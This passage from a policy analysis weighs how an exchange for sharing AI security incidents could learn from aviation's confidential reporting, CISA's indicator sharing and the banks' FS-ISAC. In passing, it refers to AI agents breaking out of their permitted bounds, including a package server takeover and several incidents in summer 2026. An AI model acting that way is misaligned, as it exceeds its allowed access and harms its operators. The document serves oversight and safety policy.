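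The labs are also becoming the vendors' competitors. OpenAI supplies defenders with models through Daybreak, and Google sells threat intelligence from Mandiant, which it bought in 2022. A vendor that sends a lab detailed records of new attacks might help it build a rival product. Nobody seems to have shown that this worry has stopped a vendor from sharing. An exchange could still address it in advance by adopting a limit on use like the one in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and by stating whether members may use the records to train security models they sell.

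The disagreement over open and closed models makes it harder to choose a host for the exchange. In Tech.eu's account of the Prague conference, Mark Weatherford of Nvidia explained the alliance's origins by pointing to talks in the White House and legislatures about new rules for AI, including open models. "We're trying to get in front of this conversation", he said. The letter that led to the alliance asked the White House to support open-source AI. A closed-model lab could reasonably suspect that its incident reports would be used as arguments in that debate, and an open-model company could suspect the same of an exchange run by the closed labs. Keeping the exchange's staff and budget separate from any lobbying would help ease both suspicions.

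### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it adds a report to the public database.

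A pilot who reports within ten days also gets some protection. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

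These reports can't show how often a mistake happens, and a count of them is at best a minimum. A pilot whose aircraft strays has a good reason to file a report if they fear a controller saw it, but may not bother otherwise. If the FAA improved its radar, the number of reports could rise without pilots making more mistakes.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants and technicians. An AI exchange could similarly collect separate reports from engineers, evaluators, deployers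 and security vendors, and use each group's reports to estimate what the others leave out.

Evidence that NASA's system reduces harm is much weaker than evidence that people use it. Reports have led airports and regulators to fix specific hazards, such as confusing signs and charts, but it is hard to say how many accidents this prevented. US airlines have become far safer since the 1970s, but over the same period they adopted ground-proximity warnings, better simulators and more reliable engines. No comparable group of airlines flew without the reporting system. The TWA crash strongly suggests that a shared warning can save lives, but it is only one case, and nobody can be sure that TWA's crew would have remembered the warning.

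### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends machine-readable indicators between government bodies and companies. It is free, and participants can receive indicators without contributing any. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the program repeatedly. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

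| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, although the 2015 Act protected companies from lawsuits over sharing during that whole period. Legal protection may be necessary, but it wasn't enough to keep participation up in this scheme. The Record reports that the inspector general partly blamed the decline up to 2022 on having no strategy to recruit and keep participants who supply data.

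The number of indicators depended on very few contributors. It collapsed in 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, and recovered in 2024 after a cybersecurity platform joined and passed on data from its own customers. The platform supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one, adding more than 4 million to each. If the annual total adds the two collections together, as the percentages suggest, it would have been under 2.3 million without the platform.

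DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even as participation grew. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, the inspector general found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". This is a familiar problem with indicators shared without context. A company can't judge whether to block a network address if it comes without a date, a reason for suspicion or a description of the attack.

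The system cost about $1 million a month to run. At 2024's volume that is a little over $1 per indicator, and at 2022's it would have been about $15. Neither figure shows whether the system was good value, because an indicator is worth nothing if nobody uses it but could be worth millions if it stops a break-in.

There is almost no evidence that these schemes reduced harm. For the 2025 review, the inspector general's office asked 135 participants for their views and heard from 10, all private organizations. Those it interviewed found the system useful and effective. Participants who have stopped paying attention to the system are unlikely to answer questions about it, so the responses probably overstate satisfaction. Mondaq reports that an earlier joint review by several inspectors general judged sharing under the 2015 Act adequate but found that barriers remained. Neither that finding nor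 the number of indicators shows that participants had fewer break-ins.

CISA could have tested whether receiving indicators sooner helped participants block attacks by sending some indicators to half of them immediately and to the rest a day later, then counting how often each half blocked a real attack. Delaying urgent warnings for an experiment would be hard to justify, but the agency could have used only low-priority indicators. An AI exchange could start with an easier measure by asking members to record each time a shared indicator reveals something their own tools missed.

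### The banks' exchange

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) began in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to set up such bodies. Banks and other financial companies pay to belong, and it now has members in about 75 countries. Members know who their peers are and deal with one another for years, so sharing should work better among them than among strangers.

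FS-ISAC hasn't removed the incentive problem. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a working paper, argues that the centre's failure to get members to share had seriously undermined its purpose. The paper also suggests that the membership rules of many such alliances can lead members either to free-ride on others' contributions or to share nothing. It proposes adding an insurance option to membership, which could in principle give members a benefit that depends on their contributions. This would be similar to the charges that Gordon and colleagues proposed, but milder.

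The best-known example of useful sharing through FS-ISAC came in 2012 and 2013, when attackers repeatedly flooded US banks' websites with traffic. Banks that had been hit passed on the attackers' IP addresses and methods so others could prepare. Conditions for sharing were unusually good because the attackers used similar methods on one bank after another, customers could already see that a website was down, and a bank revealed little about itself by describing traffic sent by someone else. When an AI lab reports a break-in by its own agent, similar companies sometimes face the same problem, but the other two advantages are missing.

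This case shows how sharing can help, but not how much. The banks also bought more capacity and hired specialist companies to filter traffic, and there is no reliable estimate of how long their sites would have been down without sharing. Gekker and colleagues say that ISACs have proven effective in finance, energy and healthcare because they combine governance, reporting and coordination in one trusted body. That explains why members might find ISACs useful, but it doesn't show that they lose less money to attackers than similar companies outside. Such a comparison would be difficult because banks that join an ISAC probably already take security more seriously.

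### What carries over to AI

NASA, which collects pilots' incident reports, has no power over pilots, and an AI exchange should likewise be separate from any regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible usually require opposite designs, so few systems manage both.

Aviation's immunity is harder to copy. It attracts reports because the FAA can end a pilot's career, so a promise not to suspend a licence is valuable. No regulator has comparable power over all the frontier developers. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier lab, so waiving it would be a weak incentive. The labs have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator can't waive either. Staffing would also be a problem. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known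 Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a $10 million budget for 2024, while Anthropic had secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon alone.

The aviation system also protects individual workers, whereas SAFE would take reports from organizations. A scheme modeled more closely on aviation's would let an on-call engineer report a near miss confidentially even if managers preferred to say nothing. Someone at OpenAI could have reported the package server takeover this way. But an engineer usually has no right to share the employer's traces, and in a small team the employer could easily guess who had filed the report. Such reports might work best as short descriptions, which the exchange could follow up by asking the company for more.

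The small number of frontier developers would make an exchange easier to organize but more fragile. Four or five companies can know one another's security staff, remember who shared last time and agree on a contribution rule in one meeting, as long as antitrust lawyers approve. But Automated Indicator Sharing lost most of its volume when one participant left, and an AI exchange would have the same weakness from the start. If one of four main labs withdrew, no number of new deployers could replace its knowledge of its own models. Fixed membership terms of two or three years, with a duty to preserve records after leaving, would make a sudden withdrawal less damaging.

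AI models are replaced quickly, so a report about one stays useful for less time. An aircraft design may fly for decades, and a report about a confusing instrument can help pilots for as long. Gekker and colleagues warn that a vulnerability in an AI system may become irrelevant within months. Suppose a finding is worth 5 to the other developer today and loses half its value every two months. After one month it is worth about 3.5, which raises the discount factor needed to sustain sharing from 0.6 to 0.85. After two months it is worth 2.5, which is less than the cost of sharing it, so the two companies together would be better off if it were not shared.

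Some lessons stay useful much longer, because an open network connection, an exposed password or a vague instruction about scope can cause trouble with any capable model. All three played a part in the summer's incidents. An exchange could share findings about one model version quickly and briefly, and spend its analysts' time on failures that the next model is likely to repeat.

Legal duties to report can also change companies' incentives by penalizing silence. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, since broad or vague duties discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. Jeanmarie suggests a similar division, with mandatory reports for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure and voluntary ones for near misses. Under either plan, companies could still choose whether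 to report most of the near misses that would have been useful in July 2026, so the exchange would still have to make sharing worthwhile for them.

McGregor notes that the government knows how safe flying is per mile, but AI has no comparable unit. If only incident totals were compared, a developer that reported ten break-ins in 100 million agent sessions would look worse than one that reported two in a million, although its rate would be one twentieth as high. Sessions also vary more in risk than miles do, since answering an email is much less risky than testing a server. SAFE would need session counts to judge its controls, and these should therefore be broken down by type of work, such as security tests with internet access. The counts would reveal something about a company's business, but far less than its traces do.
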